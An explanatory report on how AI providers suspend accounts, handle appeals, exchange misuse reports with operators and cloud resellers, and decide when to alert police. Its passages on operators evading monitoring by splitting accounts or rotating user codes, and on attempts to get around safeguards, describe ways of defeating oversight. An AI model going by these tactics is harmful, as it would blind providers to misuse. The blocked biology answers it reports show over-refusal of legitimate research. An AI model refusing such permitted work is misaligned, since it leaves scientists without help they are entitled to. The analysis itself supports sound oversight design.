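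A hold protects the firm while it waits for evidence. Customers can dispute payments for months, so if few have complained by the time the hold ends, the firm can release the money with some confidence. Even if the firm eventually returns all the money, a hold can severely harm an honest business, which may be unable to pay its staff in the meantime.

An AI provider has no money to hold against future harm, and it learns much less just by waiting. If it suspends the trainer for 30 days and nobody investigates, it will know no more about her at the end. A suspension for suspected misuse should therefore last as long as a specific task takes, such as reading the conversation or checking her credentials. This doesn't apply to a fixed suspension imposed as punishment, which is meant to deter.

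Limits on what an account can do carry over better. The provider could stop the trainer from writing emails in a bank's name until she proves that she works in security, and leave the rest of her account alone. A thief would lose the help he wanted, while she could still write her invoices and other letters. This works only when the danger comes from a particular use that the provider can reliably block. If a reviewer has good evidence that someone is planning a murder, the provider should close the whole account, because almost any conversation might help with the plan.

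## How should wrong decisions be found and put right?

Any provider that acts on large numbers of accounts will wrongly close some and wrongly restore others. A user who loses an account by mistake can complain, but a dangerous user who gets one back has no reason to object, and a potential victim may never learn that the account was restored. Appeals therefore reveal only some mistakes, and providers also have to search for the rest.

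### What a working appeal needs

The security trainer lost her account in March because a reviewer mistook a staff list for a list of victims. She could clear this up in one sentence, but only if the notice identifies the addresses as the problem and the appeal form has room for an explanation. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals.

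A new reviewer should decide the appeal, because the first may well misread the list again. The new reviewer may still defer to the first, so it helps if she reads the conversation and the trainer's explanation before the first reviewer's notes.

The provider also needs a deadline, and missing it should have a consequence. The trainer can probably wait three days, but after three weeks her clients may have hired somebody else. For an ordinary fraud suspicion, the provider could restore the account automatically when the deadline passes. A suspected murder plot should go to a senior reviewer instead.

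A reviewer who accepts the appeal must be able to undo the whole decision by restoring the trainer's login, saved chats and files, and paid plan, and by clearing her record. Someone should also examine the original mistake. If a reviewer misread one trainer's staff list, other reviewers have probably misread similar lists, and the provider can search its records for those cases instead of waiting for each user to appeal.

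### How to appeal at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI accepts appeals against warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, usually through a link in the email that announced the decision. Someone who receives a suspension and another account action at the same time has to use a separate link for each. For warnings and closures, OpenAI asks users to explain why they think it made a mistake and to give the dates of any break-in to the account, which gives a reviewer new information to consider.

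Anthropic has an appeal form for banned users, but they have to log in with the banned account to reach it, which may be impossible if a thief has taken over the account. The team that handles these appeals also designs the checks and enforces the rules. A different member of that team may review each case, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises this on its appeals page. Neither page gives a deadline for a decision, and Anthropic warns on its page that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch.

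Google can restrict a person's whole account, so a successful appeal there may have to restore access to email and photos as well as the chatbot. Sending the decision only to an inbox the user can't open would be a mistake.

### Few appeals and fewer reversals

Anthropic's report for July to December 2025 lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Users appealed about 3.6% of the bans, and about 3.3% of the appeals succeeded. The overturn rate was similar in the reports for late 2024 and early 2025, but it rose sharply in the figures for the first half of 2026.

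| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The percentages are approximate, because some appeals concern bans from an earlier period.

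Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned people less accurately, reviewed their appeals more carefully, or banned more people for reasons that are easy to get wrong, such as their location. We can't tell which, because the company doesn't break the figures down by reason. The two later reports mention violations of its terms and its rules on supported regions, while the two earlier ones mention only the usage policy. But that change had already appeared in the report for late 2025, so it doesn't explain the jump in 2026.

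The figures also leave the number of wrongful bans very uncertain. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes in the first half of 2026, or about 0.4% of its bans. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as appeals succeeded, it made about 1.2 million. The second figure is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and many of the accounts may be fakes that one person opened in bulk. But reviewers may also have wrongly rejected some appeals, which would raise the number.

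A low overturn rate can mean that a provider makes few mistakes or that it finds out about few of them. Suppose two providers each ban 100,000 accounts, publish the same figures for appeals and reversals, and never restore an account they were right to ban.

| Invented example | Careful provider | Careless provider |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Accounts banned wrongly | 200 | 20,000 |
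| Appeals from wrongly banned users | 140 | 1,190 |
| Appeals from rightly banned users | 3,460 | 2,410 |
| Total appeals | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Reversals | 119 | 119 |
| Innocent users still locked out | 81 | 19,881 |

A careful provider and a careless one can both report that 3.3% of appeals succeeded. At the careful provider, most innocent users appeal and reviewers accept 85% of their appeals. At the careless one, only about 6% of innocent users appeal, and reviewers accept 10% of those appeals. To find out which kind it is, a provider has to recheck some bans that nobody appealed and some appeals that it rejected.

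Innocent people have many reasons not to appeal. Someone who used a chatbot twice may not bother. Others may not know what they supposedly did, or may find it quicker to open a new account, even if the rules forbid it. A person wrongly accused of seeking child abuse material may be too ashamed or frightened to contact the company.

Reviewing every appeal properly would be affordable. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If each appeal took ten minutes and each reviewer spent six hours a day on appeals, about 60 reviewers on duty each day could handle them all. Ten minutes is a guess. A complicated case would take much longer, but an appeal from an obviously fake account should take less.

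### Who gets locked out by mistake?

The 42,000 reversals are better evidence of wrongful bans than any individual story, because most of the stories come only from the users themselves. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (October 2026) collected complaints from Reddit, X and Telegram by people who lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic said it uses identity checks for security and compliance but had not confirmed that nationality caused the bans.

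If the bans were based on nationality, Anthropic may have confused citizenship with location. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in every country, but a passport doesn't show where its holder lives. The subscriber could challenge that mistake by sending a New Zealand electricity bill. If Anthropic had some other reason, such as a suspicious payment, the bill wouldn't help. A user who doesn't know the reason can't tell which evidence to send.

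A wrong decision about an organisation can lock out many people at once, as allegedly happened to the 110 users at the agricultural technology company. Providers should decide appeals from organisations first, because one decision could let a hundred people get back to work while the provider continues to investigate the person who caused the trouble.

### An account restored after a weapons flag

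OpenAI may have made the opposite mistake with the alleged stalker whose account, in April 2026, a judge ordered it to keep locked. His former girlfriend sued under the name Jane Doe. She doesn't have his chats, and bases her description of OpenAI's decisions on emails between him and the company, which he copied to her.

Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), gives this sequence of events. On about August 28, 2025, OpenAI closed the man's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed immediately. Later that day OpenAI told him that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the decision and would consider no further appeals. The next day it apologised, wrote that it had closed the account incorrectly and restored his access. It didn't restore his paid subscription, so he had to write again.

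Doe reported him to OpenAI in November and asked for a permanent ban. According to the complaint, OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then never contacted her again. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial.

If the emails are genuine, OpenAI gave opposite answers about the same account within roughly a day, and the second email didn't explain what had changed. Doe alleges that a member of the safety team made the final decision. Nathan Mubasher, an attorney who commented on the case in the Daily Journal, thought that decision would be harder to defend than the chatbot's behaviour, because a person had made it "with full information".

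But we don't know what information the reviewer had. Doe alleges that the account contained chats called "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". She knows of them from a screenshot the man sent her around September 25, four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so they may not have existed when the reviewer looked. The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guessed that it referred to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates their babies. The complaint lists a file about that theory among the man's supposed research papers.

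Doe's lawyers argue that the user's arrest proved the original ban right. The arrest shows that he was probably dangerous by January, but the reviewer had to decide on the evidence available in August. The judge temporarily ordered that the account stay locked, but did not rule that OpenAI had been wrong to restore it. Bloomberg Government reported that the judge also told OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs, which should show much more clearly what a reviewer could have read. OpenAI's statement on the lawsuit, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), didn't address the decision to restore access.

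A provider could guard against this kind of mistake without knowing who is right about the case. When a reviewer has confirmed a suspicion of planned violence, two people should have to agree before the account reopens, and they should record what changed their minds. The provider should also review the decision again if it receives a credible report from a possible victim, since Doe had information in November that no reviewer could have had in August.

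The user also needs a hearing. Volokh objected that the court had restricted the man's access to ChatGPT in a case he wasn't a party to. OpenAI raised the man's free speech rights at the hearing, but a company defending itself against a lawsuit is a poor substitute for his own lawyer.

### Outside review in the European Union

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to handle complaints about their decisions free of charge. Users can complain when a platform removes their posts or suspends their accounts, and people who reported a post can complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise the process, so a platform can't leave it entirely to software. The European Commission has been pressing platforms to make appeals easier to use, and companies that fall short risk fines of up to 6% of their global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses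 platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million platform decisions in the law's first two years, and platforms overturned about 30% of them. That rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3.3% or 10.6%, because the European total includes single posts that a platform removed or made less visible, while Anthropic counts only banned accounts.

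Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the company. The platform has to cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. In that period, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases in which it could review the content. The figure was 52% where a platform had removed a user's post and 35% where it had suspended an account.

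The 35% comes from fewer than 150 decisions, although the centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions. The centre asks the platform for the last post that led to the suspension, but in most cases the platform doesn't supply it. Some platforms say they can't find it. After 30 days the centre can decide for the user by default, without judging whether the platform was right. It made more than 7,000 default decisions during the year, mainly about suspensions. If we counted those as reversals, the overall rate would be 88% instead of 59%, but most of the reversals would reflect missing evidence.

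A default decision may also achieve little, because the platform can ignore it. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't consistently hear whether platforms carry out its decisions, and every week it gets messages from users who feel let down. The average decision took 65 days, which is tolerable for a deleted photo but very slow for someone whose income depends on the account.

Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that the company set up, reviews some decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta has to follow its rulings on individual posts. The board has reversed Meta in most of the cases it has decided, but it picks a small number of difficult or important ones, so its record is very weak evidence of how often Meta gets ordinary decisions wrong.

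Most AI users have no equivalent, because Articles 20 and 21, like Article 23, don't cover private chats. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the law. AI providers could still pay an independent body to hear appeals against account closures. To avoid the problem with suspended social media accounts, they would have to agree in advance to give it, with the user's consent, the flagged conversation and the reviewer's reason. The body should also hear appeals involving the most serious accusations, because people wrongly accused of a grave crime need an independent reviewer most. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about CSAM or hacked accounts.

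### What happens to the money during a payment dispute

An AI provider that reviews its own ban is judging a dispute in which it is a party. Payment systems separate these roles more clearly. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the shop can send evidence, such as proof of delivery, to the cardholder's bank. If the shop's bank and the cardholder's bank still disagree, the card network can make the final decision.

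US rules also deal with the harm a delay can do. If a customer reports an unauthorised electronic transfer from her account, the bank generally has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days, but then it usually has to provisionally return the money while it finishes. The customer can pay her rent in the meantime, and the bank can reclaim the money if her claim turns out to be false.

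Similarly, if an AI provider can't decide the trainer's appeal within a week, it could restore all her access except the ability to write emails in a bank's name. Provisional access is riskier than provisional money, though, because the provider can't take back the help it has given.

British banks now have to give customers 90 days' notice before closing an account, which leaves time to complain and to open another one. A customer who is unhappy with the bank's answer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. An AI provider could give similar notice before cutting off a business that depends on its model, when the violation is minor and the business is already fixing it. Notice would be dangerous if the customer could use the time to finish a fraud.

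### Proving a legitimate purpose in advance

Appeals don't work well for people whose jobs keep setting off the same check. A virologist who gets five blocked answers a day would have to file 1,150 appeals in a year of 230 working days. It makes more sense to verify who she is once and then relax the relevant safeguard for her. OpenAI has a programme of this kind, Trusted Access, and the company's notice on blocked biology answers says eligible researchers can apply.

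Some researchers say they can't qualify. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, an unverified thread on OpenAI's forum, a virologist in Taiwan writes that their university has no institutional account to apply through. One of the virologist's blocked questions was whether a cell's acidity changes while a virus multiplies in it. Others say they pay for their own subscriptions because their laboratories can't afford a business plan. If they describe the programme correctly, it excludes many people with ordinary scientific reasons to ask, especially at poorer universities.

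Institutional accounts have an advantage because a university can confirm that someone works there and report when she leaves, but a provider could get much of the same information from an individual. A doctoral student in immunology proposes in the same thread that OpenAI check people yearly, using a background check, academic transcripts, grant numbers and published papers. The student concedes that background checks would be easier for Americans. Requiring published papers would also favour established scientists over beginners, so applicants should be able to choose among several kinds of proof, such as a letter from a supervisor whom the provider can contact.

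Credentials show that someone is qualified, but a qualified person may still intend harm. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The scientist, who died before any trial, would have passed almost any check of qualifications. Verified users should therefore get access only to the topics their work requires, and the provider should keep monitoring them. The provider should require much weaker proof for a question about acidity in infected cells than for a request to redesign a virus.

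Security work raises a similar problem. A company's security team can show a contract and a work address, but a researcher who looks for flaws in her spare time may have neither. She could show flaws she has reported responsibly, though a beginner would have none.

Users can lose their accounts by going through verification, if the complaints about Russian passports are accurate. A provider should therefore say before the check which documents it won't accept and whether nationality can lead to a ban. Otherwise, people who fear losing their accounts may reasonably refuse to apply, and will keep running into blocks meant for others.

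## What should operators and model providers tell each other?

When a business builds its product on another company's model, the provider may also cut off the whole business over one customer's suspected misuse if it can't tell the customers apart. The two companies could often prevent this by telling each other which requests raised the suspicion, which user sent them, and what each company has done about them. Providers' current notices often leave out the requests.

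The operator and the provider each have evidence that the other lacks, so either could easily reach the wrong decision alone. In the bank email case, the provider might see that customers of four other products asked for almost the same email that day, which suggests organised fraud. The operator might see that the user has paid with a company card for two years and that all the recipients work for the same firm, which suggests the user is a security trainer.

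### OpenAI's seven days

OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an operator's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the operator loses access to the model. The operator therefore has about a week to find the user responsible, provided someone reads the email when it arrives.

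OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that operators give each end user a safety identifier, a code made by hashing the person's username or email address. Hashing uses a formula that always turns the same input into the same code and is hard to reverse. However, anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for matches. Operators can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the formula.

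For visitors who haven't logged in, an operator can send OpenAI a code for each session, but a blocked visitor can get a new code by starting another session. The operator also has to send the code separately to each of OpenAI's APIs, so if its product attaches codes to typed messages but not to voice calls, OpenAI can't trace the calls to a user.

OpenAI treats blocked codes differently depending on the subject. For risky biology and chemistry, it currently blocks a code completely after a violation it is highly confident about, and it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". The June 2026 version of OpenAI's guide had the same rule. For hacking, the loss of access is temporary, and customers who need it back sooner can contact OpenAI's support team. If the operator sends codes, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may restrict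 the whole organisation. The general procedure allows seven days to fix the problem, while the seven days for hacking seem to be the length of the restriction.

The permanent block is hard to defend. Suppose OpenAI wrongly blocks a virology student who uses an operator's study app. The operator could give her a new code, but OpenAI asks operators to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. An operator that handed out new codes freely would also make the blocks useless. OpenAI should build a way to lift these blocks. Until then, a person should review each one before it takes effect, as one already does before OpenAI restricts a single user for hacking.

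OpenAI can now also notify an operator's software when it warns or deactivates one of the operator's users, according to OpenAI's *Webhook Events*. The message contains a case number, which the software uses to fetch a short record. OpenAI's *Safety* says the record holds the user's code, whether OpenAI issued a warning or a deactivation, and a reason, which may be blank. Unlike OpenAI's alerts about agents that may have misunderstood their instructions, the record doesn't include a request number, so an operator can trace a suspected mistake by the model more easily than suspected misuse by a customer.

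Adding request numbers to the misuse record would carry little risk. An operator that keeps logs already has the text of each request, so it would use the number only to find the right one. A criminal running a front company would learn which of his requests OpenAI had noticed, but he could often work that out from the errors.

### Counting violations across a whole account

Operators can also send hashed user codes to Anthropic, whose warnings depend on violations across the whole account. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* says the codes help it pinpoint violations, but doesn't promise that Anthropic will restrict only the user responsible.

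Neither company publishes its threshold for penalising a whole business, or says whether the threshold is a number of violations or a share of traffic. Suppose 50 of a large operator's 100,000 users are fraudsters, and 10 of a small operator's 100 users are. A limit of 20 fraudsters would penalise the large operator and spare the small one, even though 10% of the small one's users are fraudsters. A limit of 1% of users would do the reverse, but it could also penalise a new business with 50 customers for a single fraudster.

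### When a cloud company sells the model

Many businesses buy access to a model from Microsoft, Google or Amazon instead of from the company that trained it. This adds a fourth party to the provider, the operator and the end user, and the operator may not know who reads its flagged requests or whom to ask about them.

| Model and seller | Who may review flagged text | Does the model's maker get the text? |
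|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models from Microsoft | Microsoft | No |
| Claude through Microsoft | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 from Google | Google, with automated tools from both companies | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 from Amazon | Amazon | No |

When Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, it scores each customer's pattern of use. Frequent or severe harmful content raises the score. Repeated attempts to get around the safeguards also raise it because they suggest intent. Software reviews the flagged text first, and staff may look at unclear cases. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Detection may be less accurate for customers that have opted out of human review, and Microsoft may ask them to accept it again to reduce the risk of further restrictions.

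Microsoft has a different arrangement for Claude. Anthropic runs the model and processes the text, according to Microsoft, and automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety staff (InfoQ, 2026). Microsoft gives Anthropic the customer's contact details and volume of use. A business that buys both companies' models from Microsoft may therefore have to answer to Microsoft about some flags and to Anthropic about others.

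Google keeps logs of all traffic to the models it calls "Advanced AI" for up to 30 days. These models include Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Google's staff may ask a customer to clarify a flagged request, and Google may suspend customers that don't address the problem. Customers that use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must also let Google share their data with Anthropic.

Amazon seems to have changed its approach in 2026. In June, InfoQ (2026) reported that the data of customers who used Fable 5 would leave the security boundary of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Under the rules in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores the text itself, may have its staff review flagged traffic, and doesn't share the text with the model's maker. AWS emails questions to the account's address and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. If that address belongs to a former employee,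 the business could lose access to the model without knowing about the questions.

Withholding customers' text from Anthropic protects their privacy, but Anthropic may then not learn how an attacker got past Claude's safeguards. Amazon could describe the method to Anthropic without sharing the text.

Some customers find these procedures hard to use. *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503* (Powell, September 2025), a post on Microsoft's support forum, quotes a notice that gave a business 24 hours to fix a violation while Microsoft slowed its requests. The notice included sample error messages for two kinds of violation, extracting the model's reasoning and asking about dangerous biology, but Powell still had to ask which prompt had caused the problem. Twelve days later, a moderator replied that Microsoft would restore the service the next day. He advised removing phrases such as "think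 step by step" and setting up an alert to catch future errors and the prompts that caused them.

If those phrases were the cause, the business's own standing instructions had set off the check, and there was no abusive customer to find. An operator that receives a warning should therefore test its own instructions before accusing anyone.

Smaller customers may not even be able to ask about a block. In May 2026, a customer complained on another Microsoft forum that its service had been blocked for more than 24 hours and that its support plan didn't allow it to file a ticket (BharatDharmaAcademyLimited, 2026: *Azure AI Foundry HTTP 403 "unusual behavior" block on Elevate-grant resource*). This is only the customer's account, but a company that blocks a customer for suspected abuse should hear the customer's objection whatever its support plan.

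### When the operator's own check fires

In *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, Anthropic tells businesses that its safeguards can fail and that "committed partners are a second line of defense". In its *Online transaction risk management guide*, Microsoft similarly warns the companies that resell its cloud services not to rely only on its notices of suspicious activity. In January 2025 the US standards agency NIST published draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. It recommends that developers collect and respond to evidence of misuse after release, and describes how other companies in the supply chain can help. The guidance is voluntary and leaves operators to work out their own procedure.

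Suppose the letter-writing company runs its own fraud check, which flags a user who has asked for several emails in a bank's name. It could take these steps:

1. Stop the suspected harm without shutting out everybody else. The company might hold back this user's outgoing emails but let her keep writing invoices. If the requests came through a stolen API key, it should revoke the key and create a new one.
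2. Save the requests, the replies, the times, the provider's request numbers and the user's code before routine deletion removes them. The company should also record what its own software did next, because the provider can't see whether the emails went out.
3. Have a person decide what to do about the user. The trainer could show her contract with the firm whose staff she is testing, and the company could phone the firm to confirm it. If the user is a thief, it should close his account. For less serious cases, Anthropic suggests warning, slowing down or suspending users who repeatedly break the rules.
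4. Decide whether the provider needs to know. It does if someone stole the key, if the model gave seriously dangerous help, if the same attack is likely to hit other products, or if the provider has already sent a warning. The company needn't report a user whose only bad request the model refused.
5. Send the report, on the same day if the attack is still going on. A first report with gaps is more useful than a complete one a week later.
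6. Follow up. The company should check whether the user has opened another account, correct the report if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, and ask the provider whether it found the same activity elsewhere.

Contracts settle only part of the fourth step. AWS holds customers responsible for what their end users type, and Anthropic's usage policy applies to the end users of products built on Claude. Business contracts for online services commonly require customers to report unauthorised use of their accounts, which would cover a stolen key. That requirement may not cover a thief who signs up and pays, because he is an authorised customer. Providers should state in their contracts which kinds of misuse an operator has to report and how quickly.

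### What a useful report contains

The provider needs to find the requests in its own records and understand what the operator knows about them. The letter-writing company might write: "Between 14:02 and 14:40 UTC on 3 March, user 7f3a asked for 12 emails in a bank's name. The model wrote nine, and we stopped them all before they were sent. We have suspended the user, who had also uploaded about 4,000 private addresses. We have attached the request numbers. Have you seen the same text elsewhere?"

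This report leaves out the user's name, email address and payment details, because the code is enough for the provider to find his activity. It mentions the 4,000 addresses without attaching them, since they belong to possible victims who never used the service. It also omits conversations unrelated to the fraud. If the provider later needs more, it can ask for the specific item and explain why.

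An operator that thinks a block was a mistake can send a similar report. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks for the exact safety message, the model, the time and time zone, the request number and a brief description of the task with sensitive details removed. It warns against including passwords or proprietary data. The description should explain what the provider couldn't have seen, for example that the user is a trainer working for the firm that received the emails.

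The provider's reply should be just as specific. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that OpenAI's response to an appeal didn't identify the flagged prompt or the rule. The developer was building ordinary features such as logins and backups and didn't know which to change. By contrast, AWS's general abuse notices, which cover problems such as spam and attempted break-ins, describe the suspected activity and include the original complaint, sometimes with log extracts. A model provider can't share another customer's conversations, but it can give an operator the IDs of the operator's own flagged requests, the rule, the deadline and the change that would end the restriction.

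### How card networks hold merchants responsible

Card payments have a similar chain. A shop has an account with a bank, which connects it to networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The networks track fraud and disputes at each shop and can charge the bank when there are too many. The bank usually passes the charge on to the shop and may close its account. It may also add the shop to a list that other banks check before they accept a new shop.

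Under rules that Visa tightened in April 2026, a merchant in the United States or Europe has an excessive rate if fraud reports and disputes reach 1.5% of its online payments and number at least 1,500 a month. Visa then charges $8 for each report or dispute. A shop with 100,000 online payments and 2,000 fraud reports and disputes a month has a rate of 2%, so the charge would be $16,000. Because Visa looks at both the rate and the number, it doesn't penalise a huge, careful shop for its size or a tiny one for a single bad week. AI providers could also use both a rate and a number when they set thresholds for operators.

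The charges give a shop good reason to ask for a code when a payment looks suspicious, describe its products honestly, and refund unhappy customers before they go to their bank. But they reward shops that manipulate the rate. If the shop above made 40,000 tiny payments to itself, its rate would fall from 2% to about 1.4%, below the limit, even though the shop had prevented no fraud. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission and Florida sued Chargebacks911, a firm that helps merchants fight disputes, alleging that it had used small sham payments in this way for its clients. The firm settled later that year. Other merchants have spread their sales across accounts in the names of shell companies, so that no single account stands out.

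The charges therefore probably make honest merchants more careful and dishonest ones more secretive. Honest merchants want less fraud anyway, because chargebacks cost them money.

An AI operator often lacks that reason to be careful. If a thief uses the letter-writing company's assistant to empty someone's bank account, the victim and the bank bear the loss, while the company keeps the thief's subscription fee. The company may worry about its reputation or a lawsuit, but the threat of losing access to the model may be its strongest financial reason to look for misuse.

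The same threat can discourage an operator from reporting what it finds, because one that reports ten thieves may look worse than one that never searches. A dishonest operator could also split its traffic among several accounts, or send a new code with every request so that no user collects enough flags to be blocked. These tricks are harder to expose than sham payments. A cardholder who notices a false charge can see which shop took the money, but someone who falls for a fake bank email can't tell which model wrote it or whose product the thief used.

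Providers could weaken the incentive to hide misuse by promising not to count violations against an operator that found, stopped and reported them itself. Neither OpenAI's guide to its safety checks nor Anthropic's advice to operators includes that promise. A dishonest operator might then report a few users to look cooperative, so the provider should compare the reports with its own flags. If the provider's reviewers confirm misuse by 40 users and the operator has reported only two of them, the operator is either missing most of the misuse or concealing it.

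The provider could then send the operator the other 38 codes, with the request numbers, and see how it responds. An operator that investigates them within the week should keep its access, even if it attracts more thieves than its competitors do. Ignoring them is a much better reason to cut an operator off than a high count of flags.

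## When should the police or other authorities be told?

A provider can refuse a request, close an account or cut off an operator, but some flagged cases need the police, who can search a house or take away a gun. The law requires providers to report a few kinds of cases, above all those involving child sexual abuse material. In most others, including most threats of violence, the provider decides whether to report.

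OpenAI's rule is to notify the police about an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Credibility is a good test, but the risk shouldn't have to be imminent, because a person may plan an attack for months. The provider should decide whether to report based on how strong the evidence is and how serious the harm would be, and how quickly to report based mostly on how soon an attack seems likely.

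### The American duty to report child abuse material

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. A court can fine a large provider up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly fails to report, and up to $1 million after that. The law doesn't require providers to search for the material, and it mostly lets them choose which details to include in a report.

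NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to the police. According to OpenAI, a report may contain the illegal material and information about the user and the child. The number of reports is not a count of offenders, because one user can account for several reports. OpenAI may report the same image each time it turns up, and it sometimes sends supplementary reports.

OpenAI made 126,597 reports from January to June 2026, about 700 a day, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The company made about 75,000 in the same months of 2025. The increase could reflect more users, better detection or more abuse.

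Some reports are of little use to investigators. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found the material in data it collected to train its models. Amazon didn't say where the images came from, so NCMEC considered its reports impossible to act on. In 2024, investigators told Stanford University researchers that companies often left important parts of the reporting form blank, which made it hard to pick out the urgent cases.

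"AI-related" also covers very different events. A user's uploaded photo may show a child in danger now, and the account may lead police to the abuser. A typed request for a sexual story about a fictional child identifies a user but no victim. OpenAI's totals don't show how many reports were of each kind or how many led to an investigation.

Having an employee look at a file before reporting it can help the police. In 2021 a US appeals court ruled that investigators had needed a warrant to open images reported by Google, because Google's software had matched the files' fingerprints and no employee had looked at them. Some other appeals courts disagree. A reviewer might also prevent a false accusation, though not always. In 2021 Google reported a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's infected groin for a doctor. The police concluded that he had committed no crime, but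 Google still refused to restore his account, The New York Times reported in 2022. When the police clear someone a provider has reported, the provider should reconsider that person's ban.

### Other reports the law requires

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly tell the authorities of the EU country concerned if it learns something that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. If it can't work out which country that is, it can instead tell Europol, the EU's police agency, or the authorities of the country where it is based.

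This threshold is lower than OpenAI's, because a crime can be likely without being imminent. It is less clear whether the article covers private chats with an AI model. ChatGPT stores its users' conversations, as a hosting service would, but lawmakers wrote the article with posts and uploaded files in mind. A cautious provider would apply the lower threshold to its European users, and would then have to explain why it uses a higher one for Canadians.

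California and New York require a different kind of report. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to its emergency services office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours.

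These laws mainly concern disasters and failures of control, such as a stolen model that causes deaths. California's definition also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a danger that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A user who asks how to grow a pathogen would probably not trigger a report until somebody had been hurt. Neither law would clearly have required OpenAI to report the people who asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes, and a school shooting with eight victims falls far below California's threshold.

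That leaves most threats of violence to the company's judgement. US law allows but does not require a provider to hand over a user's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury makes this necessary. Canadian privacy law similarly allows but does not require a company to tell the police, on its own initiative, about a crime it has reasonable grounds to believe someone is about to commit.

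### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

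The Wall Street Journal reported after the attack that about a dozen of the company's employees had discussed the account, which contained descriptions of gun violence. Some wanted to alert Canadian police, but the company saw no credible and imminent planning, and its leaders decided against it.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria. In her letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026) explained that reviewers no longer need to see a target, means and timing, because users planning violence may not mention all three in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

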